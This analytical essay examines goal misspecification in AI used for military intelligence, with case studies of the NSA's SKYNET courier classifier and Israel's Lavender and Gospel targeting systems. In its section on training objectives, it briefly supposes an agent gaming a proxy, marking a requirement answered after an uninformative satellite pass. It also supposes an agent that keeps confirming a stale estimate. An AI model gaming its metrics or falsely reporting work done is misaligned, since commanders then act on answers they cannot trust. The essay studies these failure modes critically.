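# Autonomy and misspecified goals in AI systems for military intelligence analysis

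## How intelligence analysis gets its goals, and what an AI agent changes

Military intelligence analysis turns reports from sensors, intercepted signals, human sources and open publications into answers for a commander. Much of the work is *data fusion*, in which analysts combine reports from different sources into one account of what is happening. Armed forces have long used software for parts of this work, mostly *conventional analytics*, meaning programs that apply rules, queries or trained classifiers whose targets people set before use. They have recently begun to use *AI agents*, which usually run on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict and generate text). An agent starts from a goal, plans steps towards it, uses other software as tools, examines the results and continues without a new instruction for each step.

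AI adoption is moving quickly, at least in the United States. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) lists intelligence summaries, threat assessments, warnings and alerts among the products that the US military is using machine learning to improve. It also reports that in December 2025 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform that began with Google's Gemini, and directed all personnel to use it in their daily work.

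Most such software is *decision support*, meaning that it informs or recommends but does not itself use force. The autonomy at issue is over analysis, including what to look for, what to discard and when to stop. The system's *operators* are the analysts, targeting officers or commanders who read and act on the results. What they get depends heavily on the goal the software pursues. *Goal misspecification* is a gap between the objective a system has, through its instructions or its training, and the result its operators want. For example, software instructed to report large movements will pass over six trucks loaded with bridge sections, even if its commander mainly wants warning of a river crossing.

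To see where such gaps open, it helps to look first at how a staff gets its goals without any of this software.

### From a commander's question to a collection task

NATO's intelligence doctrine, *AJP-2*, divides the intelligence cycle into direction, collection, processing and dissemination. Goals are set during the direction stage. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01* (2014), a manual on planning collection that the Army reissued in 2021, describes that stage in enough detail to trace a single question through it.

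Suppose a division holds the west bank of a river and an enemy brigade with Russian equipment is approaching from the east. The commander asks whether the brigade will cross the river this week, because the division has one battalion in reserve and the commander must decide by Friday evening whether to send it to the river. The battalion needs a day to move.

An *intelligence requirement* is a commander's stated question that collection and analysis have to answer. Before collection starts, the intelligence staff checks that the requirement is necessary (no one has already answered it), feasible (the unit's own sensors or a higher headquarters can answer it in time) and complete (it states who needs the answer, by when, about what activity, where and why). A complete requirement might read, "Will the brigade attempt to cross between the ferry landing and the railway bridge before Sunday night,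 and at which point?" The commander gives the final validation by approving the order that contains the requirement, and may rank it as a *priority intelligence requirement*. Commanders keep the number of these small because sensors and analysts are scarce.

The staff also works backwards from the decision to set a deadline, which the manual calls the latest time information is of value. The deadline leaves time to process and deliver the information and to make the decision. Here it might be noon on Friday, so even an excellent photograph of the crossing from Saturday would have no value for this requirement.

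No sensor can observe an intention to cross, so analysts next list *indicators*, which are items of information that point towards or away from a course of action. *Russian Deliberate River Crossings* (Grau, 2019) provides the details for this example. A Russian brigade's engineers can lay a 268-metre pontoon bridge in less than an hour, so the finished bridge appears too late to be a useful indicator. Other preparations give more notice. Engineer scouts examine the banks for firm ground and a gentle slope. Air-defence units move forward to cover the site, and artillery moves up to where it can fire directly across the water. Traffic controllers and route markers appear on the trails that lead to the bank, and units waiting to cross disperse into camouflaged areas inland. None of these is conclusive alone, since guns near a river, for example, may be there to defend it. A bridging company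 that drives sixty kilometres to the rear makes a crossing less likely, unless the move is part of a deception.

Indicators are too vague to send to a drone crew, so the staff turns each one into *specific information requirements*, which name an activity, a place and a time. For example, "Has bridging equipment come forward?" becomes "Did pontoon trucks enter the wood behind the ferry landing between dusk on Tuesday and dawn on Wednesday?" The staff marks the wood on the map as a named area of interest. The intelligence staff recommends which sensors should cover it, and the operations staff issues the orders, which might send a drone over the wood, a signals unit to listen to the engineers' radio net and a patrol to the near bank. Using different types of sensor makes it harder for the enemy to fool them all.

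When the reports come back up, the staff screens each one for relevance, completeness and timeliness. If a report doesn't answer its own task, the staff, following the manual, checks whether it could answer another requirement. A report can also trigger new collection, as when a patrol hears tracked vehicles it cannot see and the staff sends a drone to look. Once a requirement is answered or no longer matters, the staff removes it from the plan and moves the sensors elsewhere. A log tracks every requirement from receipt until it is satisfied, merged or eliminated.

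In *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps*, Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025) propose how to divide responsibility for these steps. Under their proposal, the commander approves and ranks the requirements. The fusion cell, usually the largest section of the intelligence staff, develops them and their indicators. Analysts who specialise in one kind of source write the specific information requirements, and the collection management team oversees the joint effort. They propose this division because units often hand the whole requirement to a single section, leave it too broad or fail to update it as the enemy moves, and then receive more reports than they can handle.

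So the chain with a responsible person at every link is partly an ideal. Still, at each step down, someone replaces a vaguer goal with a more exact one and records it in a matrix that other people can read. An officer who doubts Friday's answer can trace it from the report to the task to the indicator, and ask whether that indicator was any good.

### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The simplest automation leaves this chain almost intact. An analyst writes a query for every report from the last 24 hours that contains "pontoon" or "bridging" and comes from within ten kilometres of the river. The analyst has chosen the words, the database and the distance. If a report mentions "engineer barges" instead, the query misses it, and anyone who reads the query can see why.

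A trained classifier automates a judgment that is hard to write as a rule. Grossman and Goldman give the example of a model that assigns an image a label from a fixed list, such as jeep, truck, tank or "none of these". Developers train it on examples that people have labelled. Such models typically produce a score, and the surrounding system acts when the score crosses a threshold. For the river, the relevant label would be "pontoon truck". If the developers never included a label for tracked ferries, the classifier cannot report them.

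The threshold determines which mistakes the operator has to accept. In an invented example, 10,020 groups of trucks pass the sensors during the week, and 20 of them carry bridging equipment. At one threshold, the classifier flags 16 of those 20, along with 100 of the 10,000 ordinary groups.

- *Recall* is the share of relevant cases that the system finds: 16 of 20 bridging groups, or 80%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of irrelevant cases that it wrongly flags: 100 of 10,000 ordinary groups, or 1%.
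- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are correct: 16 of 116 alerts, or about 14%.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, roughly six alerts in seven are wrong, because ordinary trucks so heavily outnumber the ones that matter. Raising the threshold until the classifier flags 10 of the 20 bridging groups and only 10 of the others increases precision to 50% and lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1%, but the system then misses half of the bridging groups. Which setting is better depends on how the harm of missing a bridging group compares with the harm of wasting a drone flight. The commander should make that judgment, but it can easily fall to whoever configures the software.

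Anomaly detection needs no labelled data. The software builds a statistical model of ordinary activity, for example from three months of traffic on the roads east of the river, and scores each new observation by how far it departs from that model. This can catch preparations that nobody thought to list as indicators. But the software has no representation of a river crossing, so a harvest or a flooded road may score higher than six pontoon trucks that move at night in pairs. If the enemy's engineers exercised beside the river throughout those three months, the software treats bridging equipment as ordinary and raises no alert.

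Anomaly detection also changes the order of work. In the staff's chain, the question comes first and analysts gather evidence to answer it. Here the alert comes first, and an analyst then has to work out whether it bears on any question the commander asked. People still direct the analysis by choosing the data, the baseline period and the threshold, but they do so without naming a target.

### What a language-model agent does

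It is hard to tell from the word "agentic" what is new, because firms define AI agents differently. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared large firms' definitions and identified seven features that they stress to different degrees: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning from feedback, memory, planning, collaboration, and perception of an environment. Only autonomy appeared in every definition, and the firms disagreed about what it meant. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to count them as agents.

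Defence writing also defines "agent" loosely. Friar and Payne (2025), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, describe agents as systems that analyse data, make decisions and act with minimal human intervention, which would cover a good deal of older automation. van Diggelen, Jorritsma and van der Vecht (2021), in *Teaming up with information agents*, count spam filters and virus scanners as agents. CSIS is concerned about the effect on procurement, because if a contract asks for "agentic capabilities" without specifying further, a vendor can meet it with almost anything.

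In what follows, an AI agent is a system that chooses its own next step in the light of the last result. A chatbot that answers one question from its training does not qualify, and neither does a classifier that runs unattended for a year. Most current agents work by a loop in which a language model generates text and an ordinary program around it, the orchestration framework, acts on that text:

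1. A person, or another program, supplies the model with a goal, any standing instructions and a list of tools. For the river, the tools might be a search over the report database, the pontoon-truck classifier, a map service and a form that requests new collection.
2. The model generates a plan, often a list of sub-questions. Where is the bridging company? Has the artillery moved? What did this brigade do at the last river?
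3. The model generates a request to one of the tools, for instance a database search for "bridging company" with a date range. The framework runs it.
4. The framework adds the result to the text that the model works from. If the result is long, the framework may cut or summarise it.
5. From this longer text the model generates the next step. It may follow up a lead, set a result aside, revise the plan or add a sub-goal that appeared nowhere in the instructions.
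6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model produces a final answer instead of another request, or until the agent hits a limit on time, cost or number of steps. The operator receives the answer.

Grossman and Goldman describe the same kind of system in more general terms: a language model that communicates with databases, planning systems and simulations, or a prompt that the software splits into a sequence of smaller prompts. The older tools remain in use, with the classifier now one of several tools inside the loop, and the agent inherits its errors. But the agent now breaks the question down. In steps 2 and 5, it does what the fusion cell did when it wrote indicators, and what the specialists did when they turned indicators into specific information requirements. It may do this dozens of times in a few minutes.

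Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, identified part of the difficulty before language-model agents were common. They built an experimental tool in which a user investigates an unknown drone near a military site and weighs hypotheses such as espionage, preparation for an attack or a false alarm. In its autonomous mode, simulated agents collect and process the information without the user's involvement. They found that the user could not correct the agents' mistakes, control which sources the agents opened (some of them sensitive), or use experience or intuition to steer the search. These are observations about a prototype's design, and the paper reports no performance measurements. An agent that pauses for approval would avoid much of this criticism, but each pause slows the work, and speed is part of what made the agent attractive.

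CSIS suggests that buyers ask what a system may start on its own and what needs a person's approval. The table applies that question to five ways of doing the work in the river example.

| Decision | Staff by hand | Rule or query | Trained classifier | Anomaly detection | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Commander; staff refine it | Commander; an analyst turns it into search terms | Commander; developers fix the possible labels | Nobody in advance; an analyst interprets each alert | Commander or user sets the goal; the agent writes the sub-questions |
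| The sources | Intelligence staff recommend, operations staff order | Analyst | Developers choose the training data, the unit connects the feed | Developers or analysts choose the data and the baseline period | The agent, among those it has permission to open |
| The threshold | Analyst's judgment | Analyst, in the wording of the rule | Developers or the unit, as a number | Developers or the unit, as a number | The agent, usually without stating one |
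| What to discard | Staff, after a check against other requirements | Whatever fails to match | Whatever scores below the threshold or has no label | Whatever looks ordinary | The agent, by what it leaves unopened or leaves out of the answer |
| When to stop | Commander and staff, on an answer or a deadline | Analyst | The unit, by switching it off | The unit, by switching it off | The agent, within limits set by administrators |

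The last column describes an agent with an open goal and wide permissions, but a unit can take back any of the five decisions listed there. It can restrict the agent to three databases, set a numerical threshold, require a list of discarded reports or make the agent run until a set hour. If the unit took back all five, the agent would work like a slow and expensive query. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree and depends on how the agent is configured, so it is hard to judge from the product's label.

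The row on discarding deserves the most suspicion, because its effects are the hardest for an operator to notice. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, argue that software that ranks and filters information before a person sees it has already partly determined the decision. The same is true of a staff officer who screens reports. A query discards the same things every time, for a reason anyone can read. An agent may drop a report because an early search result pointed elsewhere, then keep it in a second run on the same data. Either way, the operator sees a fluent summary. Fluency is no evidence of quality, because language models' wrong answers keep the grammar and nuance of right ones, as Grossman and Goldman note. People are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

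### Three places where a goal can be wrong

Suppose the agent reports at noon on Friday that a crossing is unlikely. The commander leaves the reserve where it is, and the brigade crosses on Saturday. The cause may be bad luck or missing data. The agent may also have pursued the wrong goal, which could have come from the objective developers used in training, the standing instruction, or a sub-goal the agent set for itself.

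**The training objective.** Developers cannot train a model directly to "be right about the enemy", because they need an objective they can score many thousands of times. Computer code is fairly easy to check, which Grossman and Goldman give as one reason language models have become so good at it. They add that warfare lacks large amounts of high-quality data. Nobody can quickly test an assessment of a brigade's intentions, so developers use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as ratings of how useful a report seems. For the river, the number of pontoon trucks near the bank could stand in for the intention to cross. That proxy works tolerably for a deliberate crossing against a prepared defence. In a hasty crossing, however, Grau explains that the leading troops cross in amphibious vehicles and the bridges and ferries follow, so the count could stay at zero until the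 enemy is already on the west bank.

A system under pressure to score well on a proxy may do so in ways that defeat the proxy's purpose, which is called *specification gaming*. For example, an agent whose training rewarded it for closing requirements might mark the river question as answered after one satellite pass over heavy cloud, which would raise its score without telling the commander anything.

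*Goal misgeneralisation* is different because it can happen even when the training objective was sound. The system learns a goal that matched the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in conditions where the two goals call for different actions. For example, if the staff's existing estimate was correct in every training exercise, an agent could learn to gather support for the existing estimate, since that always produced the right answer. If the enemy then changed plans, the agent would go on gathering support for the old estimate, with well-chosen sources and a tidy argument.

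Many such failures result from *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it processes in use. For example, Grau's figures show that vehicles in a Russian column normally travel 20 to 25 metres apart but spread out to 100 to 150 metres against an enemy with high-precision weapons. A model trained to recognise columns at the closer spacing may detect only scattered single trucks. That would be an ordinary drop in recall, with the goal unchanged. A shift becomes a problem of goals when it reveals that the system had been pursuing a different goal from the one intended.

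A well-trained agent can still receive a poor instruction. The Army manual requires a commander's critical information requirements to be specific to one operation, linked to a current or future mission and applicable only to the commander who set them. A *situation-specific instruction* to an agent is similarly limited, such as "report any pontoon trucks that enter the wood behind the ferry landing before noon on Friday". A standing goal such as "report important developments" has none of these limits. Because the user has not defined "important", the agent's training and whatever text is in its context will determine what it treats as important. It might favour large explosions over small convoys, or whatever earlier reports emphasised.

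There is a case for standing goals, because a staff that searches only for its listed indicators will miss what it failed to imagine. Cline and colleagues describe staffs that struggle even to keep their requirements current. An agent with a broad instruction might notice the route markers that nobody thought to ask about. However, the operator can no longer read the search criterion anywhere. If the agent reports nothing, the operator cannot tell whether the river is quiet or the agent has ranked river traffic below something else.

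**The agent's own sub-goals.** Even with adequate training and instructions, the agent can go wrong in steps 2 and 5 of its loop. Given the full river question, it might reason that a crossing needs a bridge, set itself the sub-goal of finding the bridging company, and find it sixty kilometres to the rear. Having met its sub-goal, it would stop and report that a crossing is unlikely, without ever looking for the amphibious vehicles. A tired analyst could make the same mistake, but in the staff's chain "locate the bridging company" would have been one of several indicators in the collection matrix, where a colleague could object to it before Friday. The agent's framework can log every tool request, so the sub-goal need not be hidden. But unless someone built in a point for approval, the agent acts on the sub-goal as soon as the model generates it, and the log helps only an operator who already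 suspects that something is missing.

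## SKYNET, a phone-metadata classifier that searched for couriers

SKYNET was a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. It searched mobile-phone records from Pakistan for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders, because they could lead to those leaders. The US news site The Intercept (2015) noted that the CIA used calling patterns to track the courier who led it to Osama bin Laden.

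Most of what outsiders know about SKYNET comes from two sets of slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. NSA's *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (2015) describes an experiment from 2012, and *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015) covers the data and the analysts' routine.

SKYNET's designers set its target before use, and the system could not change it. But that target differed from the people the designers wanted to find.

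### From phone records to a score

The programme used metadata, records of which phone contacted which, when, and through which cell tower, but not what the callers said. The NSA acquired these records from Pakistan's major telecom providers. For the courier experiment, it kept every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. That figure, from the slides, counts "selectors" (identifiers such as a phone number paired with a SIM card) rather than phones, so a person who uses three SIM cards may appear three times.

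Some of the analysis consisted of ordinary queries. Analysts wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who left the area shortly afterwards. They also looked for habits that might indicate caution:

- phones that made little use of the network or only received calls
- frequent swaps of SIM card or handset
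- phones that the owner often switched off
- repeated visits to places of interest, overnight trips and visits to airports
- companions who travelled the same route, and contacts in common

The courier classifier, one of these tools, drew on 80 features of each phone's daily pattern, social network and travel. The known couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users by one simple measure, the number of different cell sites a phone had used.

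The NSA team avoided call chaining, the older technique of starting from a suspect's number and following the calls outward. A careful courier might never phone a known suspect, but the classifier could still find him if he used his phone the way other couriers did.

### Seven known couriers

The opening question on the slides was whether the NSA, given a handful of couriers' phones, could find others that "behave similarly". Similar behaviour is a proxy for being a courier, and it identifies couriers only to the extent that few other people travel and use their phones as couriers do.

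The "handful" was seven phone-and-SIM pairs. The team tested its methods by training a model on six couriers and checking how highly it scored the seventh against random Pakistani phones, repeating this with each courier left out in turn. It assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers, which is reasonable when couriers are rare. If there were 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about two.

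The first model averaged the known couriers' features into a single profile (a centroid) and scored each phone by its closeness to that profile. Even the best version had to flag 20% of everyone else to find half of the couriers. Across the country, that would be 11 million phones.

The team then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees into a score. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of cell sites. At the threshold that found half of the held-out couriers, the false-positive rate fell to 0.18%.

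To get more training examples, the team searched NSA reports for the word "courier" together with an office code, extracted the phone numbers, and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these examples lowered the false-positive rate at 50% recall to 0.008%.

That last figure is less precise than it looks because it comes from a small test, in which 0.008% of 100,000 random phones is eight phones. The recall figure is based on seven couriers, and a model that finds three of seven could plausibly have a true recall anywhere from about 10% to about 82%. Another of the team's measures, which is higher when a model ranks the missing courier near the top of the list, got slightly worse after the team added the extra numbers.

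The extra numbers are also doubtful examples. A phone number in a report about a courier may belong to his brother or his landlord, and the slides describe no check that each one belonged to a courier. The team also kept only the numbers with interesting travel, so it selected for the behaviour that the classifier would then learn to score highly. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) warns against a similar shortcut. Intelligence agencies have few confirmed terrorists to learn from and may add names from watch lists, but those lists contain many innocent people, so the model is trained on people wrongly labelled as terrorists. The paper also points out that a dataset with more features will contain more meaningless correlations, and many are possible with eighty features and seven confirmed examples.

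### Why a reporter scored highly

The team ran its classifiers on all 55 million phones. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. Zaidan had reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda for years and had interviewed bin Laden. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an Al Jazeera employee. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

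The slides do not break his score down by feature, so any explanation of it is partly inference. The likely explanation is that the classifier measured movement and calls, and on those measures a reporter and a courier can look much the same. A reporter who covers militants travels to the cities where they and their associates are, meets people there and telephones sources. The classifier had no field for occupation, and it worked as designed in finding a phone that behaved like the seven.

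Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, argue that the result was not utterly wrong, because its accuracy depends on what a "link" to al-Qaeda means. Zaidan certainly had contact with the organisation, but contact is different from taking part in its work, and they doubt that even a very accurate classifier could infer the difference from such data. They also write that SKYNET gave Zaidan the highest probability of being a courier, but on the slide he ranks first only among phones that visited the two cities.

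The NSA presented Zaidan as an example of SKYNET's success. The slide gives him a watch-list number, from which The Intercept infers that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. If so, the classifier agreed with the watch list, which looked like confirmation. But both may have been wrong for the same reason, since a reporter's contacts also look suspicious to a human analyst. Files from bin Laden's compound suggest that al-Qaeda regarded Zaidan as a journalist. In one letter, bin Laden discussed how to handle Zaidan's questions for a documentary.

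The team's check on the full population had a similar weakness. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, which the team took as a sign that it was "on the right track". A random 500 would have contained 0.64 on average, so the classifier was much better than chance at finding people who interested the NSA. But the NSA watches people for many reasons. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The overlap with existing surveillance therefore doesn't show how many of the people the classifier found were couriers.

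### What 0.008% means on 55 million phones

At a false-positive rate of 0.008%, the classifier wrongly flags about 4,400 of the 55 million phones.

Precision also depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside the NSA knows and the NSA itself may not have known. If there were 1,000, a classifier with 50% recall would find 500 of them, alongside the 4,400 wrong flags. Precision would be 500 out of 4,900, or about 10%, so nine flags in ten would be wrong. At the earlier false-positive rate of 0.18%, the same 500 couriers would come with about 99,000 wrong flags, and precision would fall to about 0.5%.

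| Assumed number of couriers | Found at 50% recall | Precision at a 0.008% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.18% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 53% | 4.8% |

This effect also made most of the bridging-truck alerts false, and statisticians call neglecting it the base-rate fallacy. At the better rate, there would have to be about 8,800 couriers in the country for half of the flags to be correct.

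Using the 0.18% rate, Hosni and Vulpiani conclude that up to 99,000 Pakistanis may have been wrongly labelled as terrorists. That overstates what the slides support. The 99,000 are phones, some of which share an owner, and the slides don't show that the NSA labelled everyone above that threshold. The team reported the rate at 50% recall to compare models, then examined the top 500 and top 100 phones. A shorter list could have had a higher precision, but nobody can calculate it without confirming which phones on the list belonged to couriers.

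Whether 10% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged phone. If an analyst spends twenty minutes on each one, 4,900 phones is a large but possible workload, and a 10% chance of finding a courier might justify it. The same 10% chance would be terrible grounds for detaining someone, let alone killing him. Hosni and Vulpiani make the point with spam filters, for which a false-positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good.

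### The dispute over deaths

In early 2016, C. Grothoff and J. M. Porup claimed in the technology magazine Ars Technica that many of the people killed by US drones on the basis of metadata may have been innocent. They drew on a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata". Their main scientific source was Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), Ball objected that the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test a model, and that its estimate of accuracy was worthless if it had tested the model on its training records.

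Ball's first objection holds. His second applies only if the team tested the classifier on the same phones it was trained on. That was not the case for the couriers, because the team held each one out of training before scoring it. It is unclear from the slides whether the team used separate sets of the 100,000 random phones for training and testing. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples, so if the same random phones were used for both, the true false-positive rate would be higher than the reported one, and the precision figures above would be too high.

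Others replied that bad statistics do not show that anyone died because of them. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, questioned whether and how SKYNET's results informed targeting decisions. The article considers it unlikely that the programme chose targets alone, and more likely that metadata was one of several sources that analysts and commanders weighed. The NSA slides on analytics are consistent with that account, since they call for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities.

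Zaidan later sued the US government because he believed that his appearance in the slides meant he was on its so-called Kill List. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the court found his claim too speculative, since being in an intelligence database does not imply being on the Kill List. The ruling concerned whether he could sue and did not establish how the NSA used its scores. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions on the subject.

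Nothing on the public record connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike. Hayden's remark was about metadata in general, and using metadata can mean locating the phone of someone already identified by other means. The defenders are right that the inference from 99,000 flags to thousands of deaths is unsupported, but because of the secrecy, no one can prove the accusation or rule it out.

The presence of other sources is only partly reassuring. Just Security points out that such a programme produces labels such as "terrorist" or member of a suspect network, but neither is enough to make someone a lawful target, because that also depends on what the person does. It warns that where reliable human sources are scarce, a metadata result could replace that judgment. If one source is a watch list that already names the person, as in Zaidan's case, two weak pieces of evidence can look like independent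 support for each other.

### What an analyst could still inspect

SKYNET was easier to inspect than a language-model agent. Its features were fixed, so an analyst with access could look up what the classifier had measured for any phone and see what was missing, such as the owner's job. The trained model was also fixed, so the same records would produce the same score every time. An analyst could remove the Peshawar trips from one phone's record, run the model again and see how far the score fell. The team could also have scored the phones of fifty known journalists and fifty long-distance lorry drivers and counted how many passed the threshold.

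The random forest's results were harder to explain than a query's because they came from the votes of hundreds of trees, not a single rule. The centroid would have been easier to explain, since an analyst could compare a phone with the average courier feature by feature, but it flagged a fifth of the country. The forest was much more accurate, so the NSA accepted results that were somewhat harder to explain.

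The threshold was an explicit number that people could debate. A team with time to check 100 phones could take the top 100, and a lawyer could ask why it had stopped there. A commander could also lower the threshold to produce more targets, which was an issue with Lavender and the Gospel, two systems that produced target lists in Gaza.

This access helps only if someone uses it to question the target itself. The slide about Zaidan included the words "works for Al Jazeera", which was the most likely innocent explanation for his score, but whoever prepared the slide still presented him as a hit.

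## Lavender and the Gospel, systems that produced target lists in Gaza

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two data systems in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings as targets. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants, according to officers who used it. Most public information about how the systems were used comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. The IDF denies the officers' central claims.

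According to the officers, Lavender was a trained classifier that flagged people who resembled known cases, much as SKYNET did. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel was an AI agent. The officers also described what happened between the score and the strike, which is missing from the public record on SKYNET.

### What each system produced

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They described the Gospel as a system that processed more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. A former officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. The IDF (2024), in an article last updated in October 2026, describes a smaller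 role, in which the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests which physical objects an analyst should research.

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said developers gave Lavender data on known operatives of the two groups' military wings. The software learned which characteristics those people shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100.

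The magazine did not publish a list of Lavender's features, but it found examples of features for a similar "target machine" in a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. If Lavender used features like these, the war would have caused a distribution shift, because behaviour that was unusual in the training data would have become common among people with no connection to Hamas. One source told the magazine that Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime, and people who flee bombing also change address.

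For about two weeks, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that it had correctly identified 90% of them as affiliated with Hamas. On that basis, the sources said, the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Officers were then to treat its selection of a person more or less as an order, and did not have to ask why he was on the list or look at the raw intelligence. Lavender gained autonomy because staff gave up this check, and the sources describe no change to the software at that point.

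### The reported figures and the denial

The best-known figure about Lavender is 37,000, the number of Palestinians it marked as suspected militants. +972 Magazine attributes the figure to four of its six sources. One of them, a senior officer the magazine calls B., said that this was the system's peak and that the number changed all the time. The figure therefore counts people marked at one moment and does not measure how many of them the army attacked. Later accounts sometimes omit that it was a peak. The Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal analysis by Emelie Andersin of Leiden University, gives the figure as "at least 37,000", which presents it as a minimum.

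The 10% error rate comes from the hand-checked sample. That check measured precision but not recall, because nobody checked the people Lavender had left out. With several hundred cases, the sampling error is only a few percentage points, so sample size is not the main reason to doubt the result.

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone and describes his own routine for alleged junior militants. He used the time to check that the target was a man, which he said was quick because one could tell from the voice. Other sources also said this was the only check the army required before bombing such a person's house. B. added that a strike still depended on an assessment of how many civilians it would kill.

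In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives it could attack. Under the procedure described in the longer IDF article, an analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

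The two accounts are partly compatible, because the IDF mostly describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. Officers can be required to examine each target independently and still not have time to do so. But the accounts conflict over what Lavender is. A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides, gives the officers' description some support. The lecturer, "Col. Yoav", described a machine that takes data on known Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said that Israel had used it in May 2021 to find the commanders of missile squads, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, so the lecture does not prove that Lavender worked this way. It makes a blanket denial that the army uses such systems harder to accept, unless the army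 had stopped using them by 2024.

The coverage draws on fewer independent sources than its volume suggests. The Guardian also published the officers' testimony, but according to Fortune (2024), +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper. Human Rights Watch (2024) based its explanation of the two systems on official statements, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and material that the Israeli military had put online, apparently in error. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. In its view, the evidence nevertheless points to speed more than accuracy.

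Legal scholars differ in how they handle this uncertainty. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, opens with the statement that an analysis shows Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Andersin mostly writes in conditionals, such as "if this reporting is accurate", which fits the evidence better.

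The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But officers reportedly got approval about two weeks into the war to adopt Lavender's lists automatically, and another source said the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later. The sources may have worked in different rooms or remembered the dates differently. If E. is right, officers followed Lavender with little checking for only a short time.

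### A threshold that moved

B. told the magazine that on days without enough highly rated targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold," and that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. Col. Yoav said in his lecture that his staff ranked the results and then determined the threshold. So there is good evidence that people could set a threshold on a system of this kind, but B. is the only source the magazine quotes as saying that they lowered it because targets had run short.

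In an invented example, a territory has one million adults, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. (In 2023, +972 Magazine reported an Israeli estimate that Hamas had about 30,000 members.) A classifier rates every adult. At a high threshold, it flags 50% of members and 0.2% of non-members. When staff lower the threshold, it flags 80% of members and 2% of non-members.

| | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Total flagged | Share wrong |
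|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 15,000 | 1,940 | 16,940 | 11% |
| Low threshold | 24,000 | 19,400 | 43,400 | 45% |
| People added by the change | 9,000 | 17,460 | 26,460 | 66% |

A false-positive rate of 2% across 970,000 people wrongly flags 19,400 of them, which is the same base-rate problem that SKYNET had. The last row matters most to an officer who has already used all the names above the high threshold. He draws his next targets from the people added when the threshold was lowered, and two in three of those people are wrongly flagged.

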